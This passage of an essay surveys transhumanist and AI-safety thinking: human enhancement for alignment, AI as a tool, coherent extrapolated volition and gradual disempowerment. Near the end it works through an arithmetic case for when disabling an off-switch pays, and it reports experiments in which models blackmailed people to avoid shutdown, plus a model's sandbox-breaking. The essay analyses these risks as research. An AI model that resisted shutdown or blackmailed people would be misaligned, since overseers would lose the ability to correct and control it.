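Nobody knows how to reliably give a machine human values, whereas a person already has them. This is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, where they write that humans come "pre-aligned". A moderately enhanced person would have essentially the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. Other people could probably understand her reasoning, and would have some chance of telling whether she was kind, because people have a lot of practice judging each other.

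The strength of this argument depends on how people are made smarter. It is most convincing for someone who simply inherited an unusually good combination of ordinary genes. It also applies to an upload if the emulation is accurate, but a slightly inaccurate emulation might be a person with subtle brain damage. It hardly applies to a merger of human and machine in which software does most of the thinking.

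Vinge had hoped that amplification would turn out to be clearly safer, but he thought it would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind that engineers built from nothing might be gentler than one "based on fang and talon". He has a point that human values include ambition and cruelty, but the engineers would need to know how to make the new mind gentle.

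Intelligence might also change what a person wants. The reader who asked about ChatGPT also objected that the hard part of alignment is increasing intelligence while keeping preferences the same, and that nobody has solved this for people either. Vinge wondered whether a mind that had grown enormously would have any fellow-feeling for what it used to be. This is close to Agar's worry that a radically enhanced person would lose touch with her old attachments, but here the change would also affect everyone else.

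Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they want people only "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These people would need to be clever enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves. This is a good answer for such small enhancements, because very intelligent people already exist and do not seem to have alien values. It does not support the transhumanist hope of going much further, where motivation might change as much as ability.

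They take the danger of a power grab more seriously. They suggest choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. Most of these precautions would also help with ordinary people in powerful positions, but their record there is mixed. Nobody can select an embryo for visible altruism, so a programme based on embryos would have to wait until the children grew up to see which of them were altruistic.

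### Halting AI and enhancing people

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's central claim, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development, but they do not say that humanity should never build a superintelligence. They think the alignment problem has a solution, but that present researchers are nowhere near it and may not be able to recognise a wrong answer.

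To explain this, they compare today's researchers to alchemists. An alchemist who thought he had learned to turn lead into gold felt much like a chemist who really had. In principle the two states of mind should differ, but the alchemists did not notice a difference. People usually survive such mistakes, find out they were wrong and try again, but they could not do so if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone.

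Many AI companies hope that AI will do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. If the problem must be passed to someone more capable, they think it would be better to make people smarter. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and might learn to expect an idea to work only when it would.

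Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal assumes that better judgement comes with greater intelligence, and the evidence for that is not encouraging. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy. Von Neumann, one of the two people they name as a starting point, reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom mentions the remark in a footnote to his 2002 paper on existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people smarter than von Neumann. But if being that clever did not cure overconfidence, being a little cleverer might not either. A programme might do better to select and train people for good judgement directly.

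Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are not experts in the biology, that the plan may not work, and that enhancement is only the most promising of several things to do after a shutdown. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, where they invite scientists and funders to get in touch, they add that smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. Such people could design better treaties, and by speeding up medicine and science they would leave less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

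Some of the people most afraid of AI want to breed or engineer geniuses. They have never objected to intelligence itself, only to powerful minds whose motives nobody understands or controls, and they think they understand human motives well enough. The remedy also becomes more attractive as alignment looks harder, because anyone who thinks alignment is beyond present human ability must either give up superintelligence for good or find better researchers. Yudkowsky, who as a teenager hoped to hasten superhuman intelligence, chose the second option.

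They write that allies who find enhancement repugnant can still support a shutdown and argue about the rest once the immediate danger is over.

### The child of 2027

If parents choose an embryo for intelligence early in 2027, the child could be born at the end of that year. If she finishes a doctorate at 27, she will begin independent research near the end of 2054 and will have done it for ten years by late 2064.

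The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year she would be born, unless companies deliberately slow down. The median forecast on Metaculus in June 2025 put general AI in 2033, when she would be in her first years at school. The much more cautious forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, when she would be an undergraduate. Of the forecasts discussed earlier, only the survey's date of 2116 for the full automation of labour would leave her a whole career in which to help.

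So the plan needs a long halt. If superhuman AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, governments would have to hold it back for about 36 years to give this one child ten years of research. The large gains that advocates want would take longer, since nobody can yet produce them and the first attempts would need careful testing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers would need years or decades without an arms race.

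This is why enhancing adults matters so much to the plan, even though it is more speculative. If doctors had a safe treatment by 2037 (an invented and very optimistic date), working scientists could take it and have their ten years by 2047, and the halt would last 19 years instead of 36. Nothing similar can shorten a childhood, however much governments spend on genetics.

### Changing the order of inventions

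This plan rests on a more general idea of Bostrom's. In 2002 he argued that people probably cannot prevent a technology with great commercial value for ever, but they can influence how fast it develops and what comes before it. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. With biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines and sensors and to delay biological weapons. Even if every technology arrives eventually, having a defence a few years before the weapon can determine whether people survive.

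Intelligence amplification was on his list of technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", along with information technology and surveillance, because wiser societies would handle many dangers better. In a footnote he conceded that it would also make wicked people better at being wicked. AI raises a similar problem, since cleverer people could work on alignment but could also take jobs at AI companies and build superhuman machines sooner. Amplification helps only if it speeds up safety research more than AI development, or if a halt prevents that development.

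In 2002 Bostrom also included superintelligence among the technologies to develop early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could then help with other threats, such as self-replicating weapons built by nanotechnology. But if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, he thought it might be better to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

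People may have to face superintelligence sooner or later, but the danger could depend on when they do. If uploads or enhanced researchers could cut the risk from 50% to 5%, to take invented figures, a delay of several decades would be very valuable, unless other disasters were likely in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think the reduction would be about that large and that governments could enforce the delay. Vinge, by contrast, thought the competitive advantages of automation were so large that a country which forbade it would merely ensure that someone else developed it first.

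## Who steers once machines outperform people

Unless governments hold AI back for decades, machines will probably outperform people at most intellectual work before enhancement helps many people keep up. Transhumanists usually pictured people, or former people, leading the change. If machines lead it instead, it is less clear in what sense humans are bringing the change about.

People could steer in three senses. They could do the work themselves, by making the discoveries and running the companies and governments. They could decide the direction and leave the work to machines. Or they could consent, which requires that somebody ask them and that they be able to refuse. A taxi passenger doesn't drive, but she chooses the destination and agreed to get in. If the driver took her somewhere else because he was sure she would like it better, she would not have chosen the direction and probably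 would not have consented to the trip, even if she liked the place.

### Choice over one's own body

Transhumanists have thought most about consent, and mostly about the consent of individuals. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Max More may have coined the term "morphological freedom" in a 1993 article, where he defined it as "the ability to alter bodily form at will" through means such as surgery, genetic engineering and uploading.

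Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, an essay based on a 2001 talk, turns this ability into a right. He starts from the rights to live and to seek happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, so they need the freedom to pursue their own. That freedom is of little use to someone whose body is controlled by someone else, so people also need a right to their bodies. He derives the right to change one's body from that right and freedom together. He includes the brain, because forbidding a change to the brain also forbids the thoughts it would have made possible.

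The right to change one's own body is a negative right, so nobody may stop a person from having green skin, but nobody has to help them get it. Nor may anyone force a change on them, and Sandberg thinks this protection may be the best reason to accept the right. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have long since come to see their disability as part of who they are. Sandberg would leave such decisions to individuals, because one person's mistake stays small while a central authority's mistake affects everyone.

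Morphological freedom protects consent well where a person's own body is concerned, but it does very little for the other two senses. A woman free to upload herself has no more influence than before over what the machines around her are building, and she may not be able to afford the procedure. Sandberg expects prices to fall quickly and thinks a tolerant society would value the people who refuse. He may well be right about prices, but tolerance would not help someone who refused an implant that every employer expected. He also confines his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, which are the changes that could most easily affect whether a person would go on consenting.

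### AI as a permanent tool

Another way to keep people in charge is to build machines that keep taking orders. Microsoft set out a detailed version of this approach in September 2026, in a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that, under the code, AI should remain a tool. If instructions conflict, the code comes first, then the policies of the business operating the model, then the user's wishes. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the requirements for human control.

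Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, they also must not expand their own goals, and should fail a task rather than break a rule. Microsoft also declares that its models are not conscious. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, the company rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights, whereas Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about the moral status of its own model. Humanity+ counts synthetic minds as one kind of posthuman, so Microsoft's policy would keep such posthumans permanently subordinate.

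Microsoft's code of conduct is only a statement of intent so far, as the company has not trained any model on it. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked the public which parts were too vague to evaluate.

Under the tool approach, people give up most or all of the work to machines in order to keep control of the direction. But "human control" can mean control by very few humans. In Microsoft's hierarchy, the company writes the top layer and its business customers write the next, while people who neither build nor use the models have no place. A six-week public consultation lets people give their views, but those who dislike the outcome have no way to refuse it.

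### What people would want on reflection

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence could act without waiting for orders, but it would take its goals from the whole of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is B, because he would have chosen B if he had known.

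The machine would model everyone's mind and work out what each person would want if they knew more, had longer to think, were a better person and had grown up further with others. It would then look for agreement, considering how strong and settled each wish was as well as how many people held it. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. In the first version of the idea, preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine was supposed to stop safely rather than guess.

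Yudkowsky wanted this only as a starting point. The machine's first task would be to find out what humanity would want running instead, which might be another AI, a constitution or nothing. He therefore thought humanity would never be handing its destiny to an "external god". In a message to the SL4 mailing list, he explained that the collective volition would decide what the AI's code should be, so the AI would not be a separate agent trying to please it.

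Yudkowsky's proposal is an ingenious answer to the worry that programmers might make their own moral mistakes permanent. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But the proposal gives most weight to the wishes of predicted versions of us, who do not exist, and the real people might hear their conclusions and object. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should give way if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thought different precautions applied to a machine, partly because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of meddling.

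He was also certain that something about a good future would horrify us, much as America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. This makes consent very difficult, since a veto for present people could block real moral progress, but without one they would have to accept whatever came. He raised the possibility of a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He was not sure the plan needed one, but if it did, that person's answer would be the only actual consent humanity gave.

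LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the scheme, that it would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) objects that it discounts the politics that come before the singularity. This is a serious omission, because some group has to get the machine built and choose the starting procedure. Yudkowsky concedes the point about choosing the procedure, writing that the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision.

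### A single authority at the top

A machine that could set background rules for everyone would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government with enough power would also qualify, and so would a dictatorship. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

In his view, one reason to favour a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. Suppose two countries would both prefer to keep people in command of their armies, but each would lose a war if only the other automated. Both will automate, though neither wants to, unless an authority above them forbids it.

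Sandberg's remark about central mistakes applies fully to a singleton, because people would have nowhere else to go and no rival whose better policy they could copy. A singleton could guarantee or abolish morphological freedom everywhere. By definition, a single agency would decide the direction, but the definition leaves open whether any people would belong to that agency.

| Position | Doing the work | Deciding the direction | Consenting |
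|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological freedom | Only people who enhance themselves enough | Each person over her own body, nobody over the whole | Yes, to changes in oneself |
| AI as a tool | Less and less | Yes, but mainly whoever owns or runs the machines | Only if institutions ask |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | No | Predicted, improved versions of people | Very little, perhaps one judge |
| Singleton | Depends on its policy | Depends on who controls it | Depends on how it came about |

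None of these positions guarantees that ordinary people will keep doing the work. Most of their defenders assume that people can give it up and still set the direction or be asked for their consent.

### How influence could drain away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that assumption. In their scenario, people lose control even if every machine does roughly what its owner asks. Most stories about losing control to AI instead involve a machine that deceives people and then seizes power.

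Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the labour and the thinking. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and around 60% of GDP goes to labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has the money because somebody wants her work too. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who come from the population and might refuse to fire on it.

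If machines become better and cheaper at all this, both causes weaken. A general strike would ruin a hypothetical government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. If taxes on AI companies later bring in 95% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 5%, and automated police could deal with any demonstrations. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

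Machines may also be better at acting on bad incentives that already exist. Companies have long profited from addictive products, and an AI could find out what each customer finds addictive. Harmful ideologies used to have a limit, because a community that adopted one too fully tended to fail, and the ideology failed with it. An ideology that spreads among machines would not need a healthy human community to survive.

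Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, can backfire. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that gain from automation can also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising for more of it. A firm or country that insisted on slower human decisions would fall behind those that did not, so the overall result can come about even if nobody wants it.

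People could lose control and still live comfortably. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell to 2%, people would be twice as rich but would control only a fiftieth of what happened. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, and that the process could end in extinction.

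Microsoft's code would not prevent any of this, even if it were obeyed perfectly. An owner who can switch off one machine may still be unable to switch off a whole country's accounting, logistics and policing.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that people would own the machines. Someone with shares in AI companies, and an honest AI to invest for her, could live well without a job and keep her economic influence. But she would depend entirely on the state to enforce her property rights, and she would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped. People who own nothing when the change begins would need redistribution from the start. Ownership might therefore preserve human power but concentrate it among fewer people.

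*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also disputes that handing over decisions to AI is bad, arguing that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to let a truly aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. This is a fair point about results, but a good result would not show that people had chosen it. The argument also depends heavily on what "aligned" means, since an AI could be very well aligned with a ministry's goals and still be bad for the citizens.

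Even a faithful AI adviser for every person might not be enough. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the paper says the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might compete to make binding threats so clever that they make a settlement impossible. He says he is not certain, and nobody has good evidence either way.

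Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises AI scenarios in which every reaction makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, and the fighting has changed how they used them. He thinks the greatest disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but do not yet have, which he calls a "social singularity".

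Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it starts. But that would come fairly late, and Jedlička's objection is strongest for the years before it, when workers can still strike and soldiers can refuse orders. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore feel least inclined to resist while they still could.

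The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. But kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a war over it and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered him.

The argument establishes that human influence would lose one important support, but leaves open whether something else could sustain it. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich, probably because its institutions were older than the oil, although it still needs its citizens to work. Laws passed while governments still depend on people might last in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence and strengthening it early, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping its decline.

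### Life in a solved world

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* asks what people would do all day if the machines treated them well, wealth was shared and they kept their rights. He assumes that humanity has already solved the technical and political problems so that he can focus on this question.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. It is the milder case, since people could still fill their time with sport, study and family life. Under deep redundancy, much of that activity would lose its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug gave the same fitness, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into the brain. A robot might also comfort a child better than a parent could.

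People with such technology could alter their brains to avoid boredom, so Bostrom is more interested in whether their lives would be good. He points out that they could still have pleasure and rich experience, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as a climber does when she chooses not to take a helicopter to the summit. Some natural purposes might remain too, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died, if the promise was to do something personally.

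These are good answers about how a person could fill a life, and they suit transhumanists, who have always hoped for new kinds of enjoyment. But they give people control only over their own days, with no say in where civilisation is going. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried about a similar future, citing the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and take away their liberty. He counted self-reliance among the things he valued in humanity, and a perfect helper threatens it.

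### Resignation and refusal in late 2026

By November 2026 these questions had reached the AI laboratories. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a leading laboratory who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative once it arrived. He was more afraid that everyone would die. In 2004 Yudkowsky had also called rule by a humane god "better" than being dead, though he treated it as a fallback.

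Teslo found it alarmingly common in San Francisco for people who want humanity to survive to favor letting AI decide its future, an idea some call "handoverism". She distinguishes them from the few who would welcome human extinction. She had been in the city for three weeks, so her account cannot show how many people think this way. Her main example is an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed.

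Alexander's proposal gives up more control than coherent extrapolated volition does, because the machine would follow its own judgement instead of a prediction of ours. It still leaves humans one real decision, whether to hand over control. Whether that decision counts as consent depends on who makes it, since a few hundred laboratory staff could not consent for eight billion people.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, opposed handing control to machines. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Altman put his objection more personally in remarks that appear in Business Today's *Sam Altman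 warns of AI takeover*, saying he did not want to be a Labrador. The two also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, and say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

This is a considerable change from 2017, when Altman thought merging with machines was probably the best humanity could hope for. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the promise includes no number. Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

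Downes has a point, since a limit may not hold anyone back for long if the people proposing it expect to raise it. But Altman attaches conditions, saying the limits can rise as confidence in safety grows and "as human capabilities grow". If people became more intelligent, machines could too, and the permitted gap would stay the same. Altman and Brockman are trying to protect people's ability to decide the direction, even if machines do the work, and OpenAI still plans to build its automated AI researcher.

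## The dangers each literature puts first

Altman and Brockman fear losing control to machines. Transhumanists saw that danger early, but they also feared that people might never get the chance to change themselves, a concern that hardly appears in AI-safety writing.

### Bans and stagnation

In 2002 George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty that would treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as "crimes against humanity". They expected posthumans to see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and thought ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that enhancement would probably produce a continuous range of people, not two species. Bostrom adds that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this.

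A permanent ban would have to cover the whole world, but Bostrom thought progress might also stop without any ban. Many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and in some places technology has stood still or gone backwards for long periods. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors might never rebuild because we had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach.

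Transhumanists usually answer the threat of bans by appealing to individual freedom, though they don't oppose every ban. Bostrom argued in 2002 that countries should be ready to use force, even pre-emptively, against a state that insisted on developing self-replicating nanomachines without controls. Someone can consistently want freedom to enhance and strict limits on weapons. It is harder to apply both principles to a technology, such as superintelligence, that might be used both for enhancement and as a weapon.

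### Enhancement for some

Bostrom recounts that in 2004 *Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight prominent intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to humanity's welfare. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism.

In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that equality might be the first thing transhumanism damages. Liberal societies give everyone equal rights because they believe that all people share a human essence, which matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Including women and black people took long political fights. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and Fukuyama asks what rights the enhanced would then claim over those left behind, especially in poor countries. He also thinks that our good traits depend on our bad ones, that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that nobody could predict the result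 of changing either kind of trait.

Bostrom replies that societies can extend moral status to posthumans without taking it from anyone else, as Western societies did when they extended it to women and to men without property. *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* adds that anyone with enough capacities to count as a person now will still have them, however much others enhance themselves. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* finds Fukuyama inconsistent because he gives more weight to the benefits when gene editing treats an illness and to the social risks when it enhances someone, without explaining why.

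Unenhanced people may not get what these replies show they would deserve. An unenhanced woman could keep every legal right and still be turned down for every job she applied for. Fukuyama's best question is whether anyone could hold back from enhancement once some people had moved ahead. Suppose a hundred people apply for ten jobs, and a drug improves their test scores but ruins their sleep. Once one applicant takes it, the others have a reason to take it too. If they all do, there are still only ten jobs, and all hundred applicants sleep badly. A right to refuse the drug would not help much, because nobody is forcing them to take it, but a rule that bound all the applicants might.

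The problem is smaller for enhancements that are just as useful when other people have them too, such as resistance to cancer. Intelligence falls in between, since someone more intelligent than me may take my job but may also cure my illness.

### Parents who choose

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with children, who cannot consent to enhancement. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), he compares genetic choices with upbringing. A girl whose parents push her to play the piano can argue with them, refuse to practise, and later work out what their ambition did to her. If they chose her genes for music, she cannot answer back in the same way, because their intention is part of her body and she can't undo it. If she rejected it, she might no longer feel that she was the "undivided author" of her own life. Habermas makes an exception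 for preventing severe illness, because a doctor can reasonably assume that the future child would agree.

For Habermas, the harm would come from a child learning that someone else had designed her. He does not claim that genes fix what people do. He admits that she might not mind, or might happily adopt her parents' plan as her own, but he thinks nobody can guarantee that she will.

Herissone-Kelly's *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement* collects two objections. John Harris, who favours enhancement, points out that parents and teachers have always shaped children profoundly, so if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. Michael Sandel, who opposes enhancement, observes that no one picks her own genes, so the parents have not taken a choice away from her. Bostrom adds that health, intelligence and self-control usually open more paths than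 they close. He recalls predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer psychologically when they found out, which proved entirely false. That is encouraging, but most of those parents were not trying to have a child with particular talents.

Herissone-Kelly suspects that Habermas's worry applies better to adults who enhance themselves. He imagines altering his own genes to run a four-minute mile, and feels that the achievement would not really be his. He offers this largely as an intuition, and not everyone will share it. A student who takes medicine to help her concentrate, for example, may reasonably think she wrote her own essay.

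Habermas's argument is strongest against the plan, which he did not discuss, to produce exceptionally intelligent children who might solve the alignment problem. Their parents would expect them to save the species, and it is hard to think of a heavier expectation. Bostrom would reply that such a child could become a violinist instead, but if she is free to do that, the people who planned her birth cannot count on her help with alignment.

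### One mind far ahead

Bostrom also feared a single enhanced person. Suppose a laboratory uploads a woman before anyone has built human-level AI. She could speed up her mind, give it more hardware or streamline its structure, and so start Good's intelligence explosion from a human mind. At a thousand times the speed of a brain, she would get nineteen years of thinking done in a week. If everyone else remained at roughly human level, she could prevent anyone else from uploading and invent technologies that nobody could counter.

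She could take over even if nobody had programmed her badly. She might have ordinary human values, including selfish ones, and the world would then reflect one person's preferences.

The scenario depends on her lead being sudden. If the same laboratory uploaded nine other people that month, they might keep her in check. The scenario also depends on uploads coming before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely given the state of brain research.

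AI-risk writers worry more about a company or government controlling the first superintelligence. Bostrom's 2002 list also included this danger, in the form of a small group that could choose the machine's goals and impose its own values on the world. Solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger and might make it worse, because a machine that always does what its owner intends would be more useful to a dictator than an unreliable one.

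### Selecting away what people value

Another of Bostrom's dangers needs neither a tyrant nor a programming mistake. He outlined it in an appendix in 2002, in eleven steps, and gave the full version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). The argument can be reduced to seven links:

1. Evolution has produced minds and pleasures that we value. But only planets where this happened have anyone to notice it, so our past success does not show that evolution reliably favours such things.
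2. Human evolution is slow mainly because each generation takes at least fifteen years or so.
3. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly and rewrite themselves, so selection among them could be very fast.
4. The activities that pay best in their world may not be the ones we value. Minds that spend resources on play or friendship would then fall behind.
5. With perfectly secure property, those minds would keep what they had and shrink only as a share of the whole. Without it, more efficient rivals might take everything.
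6. A society could tax the rivals and subsidise the minds it valued, but it would lose ground to any society that did not.
7. So only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could keep up such a policy, and one may never form.

Bostrom describes two versions of the outcome. In one, uploads outsource arithmetic to a specialist module, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Assemblies of modules outcompete whole minds, until society is immensely rich but nobody in it is conscious. In the other version, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery.

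Population growth makes competition harsher. If an upload and all its copies each made a new copy every day, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. No economy could grow that fast, so income per upload would fall until it barely covered the cost of running one. Bostrom thinks people have escaped this trap for two centuries because they reproduce slowly and often want few children.

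Even a small disadvantage compounds. Suppose two kinds of mind, workers and hobbyists, start with equal wealth. The workers increase theirs by 10% each round, while the hobbyists spend a little on music and increase theirs by 9%. After 500 rounds, the hobbyists own about 1% of the total, although they are vastly richer than when they started. If each round took a day, this would happen in less than a year and a half.

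The fourth link is the weakest. Bostrom gives reasons why valued activities might become uncompetitive, but he says we have no strong reason to think they will or won't. He is sceptical that art and humour would survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays are also wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

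None of this makes the bad outcome likely. Play and curiosity may help minds discover things, and nobody knows whether a mind could do first-rate research without being conscious. A mind that loved music could also work as hard as its rivals now and enjoy music later, but if it never dared to stop working, the result would be much the same.

Bostrom also has doubts about the fifth link. Intelligent minds can form alliances, and might be able to commit to them permanently, so some hobbyists could end up on the winning side. His argument doesn't depend on extinction, because he would still count a tiny share of the universe's resources as an enormous loss, but it fails if the things we value turn out to be useful.

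Competition also drives the gradual loss of human influence that AI-risk writers now describe, but ordinary companies and governments are enough to start it.

### A capable machine with the wrong goal

The danger most associated with AI-risk writing is a machine that competently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

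The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a great many goals would lead to this outcome, not just a few strange ones. Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need to keep running, and both can make use of more computers.

The reason to resist shutdown can be written as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the machine's chance of reaching its goal if nobody interferes, and *s* the chance that someone switches it off first. Let *c* be the chance of success it gives up by disabling the switch, perhaps because doing so takes time or makes people suspicious. Its chances are:

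- (1 − *s*) × *p* if it leaves the switch alone
- *p* − *c* if it disables the switch

Disabling the switch is better whenever *c* is smaller than *s* × *p*. If *p* is 90%, *s* is 10% and *c* is two percentage points, the machine succeeds 81% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 88% of the time if it disables it. The calculation is the same whether the goal is medicine or paperclips, and the machine doesn't have to fear death for it to apply. Similarly, a machine can leave extra money or computing power unused, so having more seldom hurts its chances and often helps.

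The instrumental convergence argument assumes a machine that understands it can be switched off and chooses actions for their effect on a goal that extends some way into the future. The argument is much weaker for a system whose only goal is to finish its current answer, or one whose goals also include letting people correct it. Engineers might be able to build such systems. Instrumental convergence explains why disaster does not require a bizarre goal, but we can't infer from it how likely engineers are to fail.

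### Misuse

A machine can also do exactly what its user wants when the user wants something terrible. Bostrom's list of ways humanity could go extinct included a doomsday virus made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". He mentioned Australian researchers who accidentally created a form of mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. AI-risk writers worry that a capable model could give someone with little training the skill to make a similarly deadly human virus on purpose.

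Misuse is hard to prevent because the same skill often has legitimate uses. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Attackers could use that ability, but Mozilla also uses Claude models to find and fix bugs in the Firefox browser. Anthropic therefore sells the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

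### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now look for misaligned behaviour in real systems, at least in small ways. In one of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, a model handled a fictional company's e-mail, which revealed that an executive meant to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in such scenarios, which involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Blackmail to avoid shutdown is the sort of resistance that the theory predicts, but the researchers had designed the situation to provoke it. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

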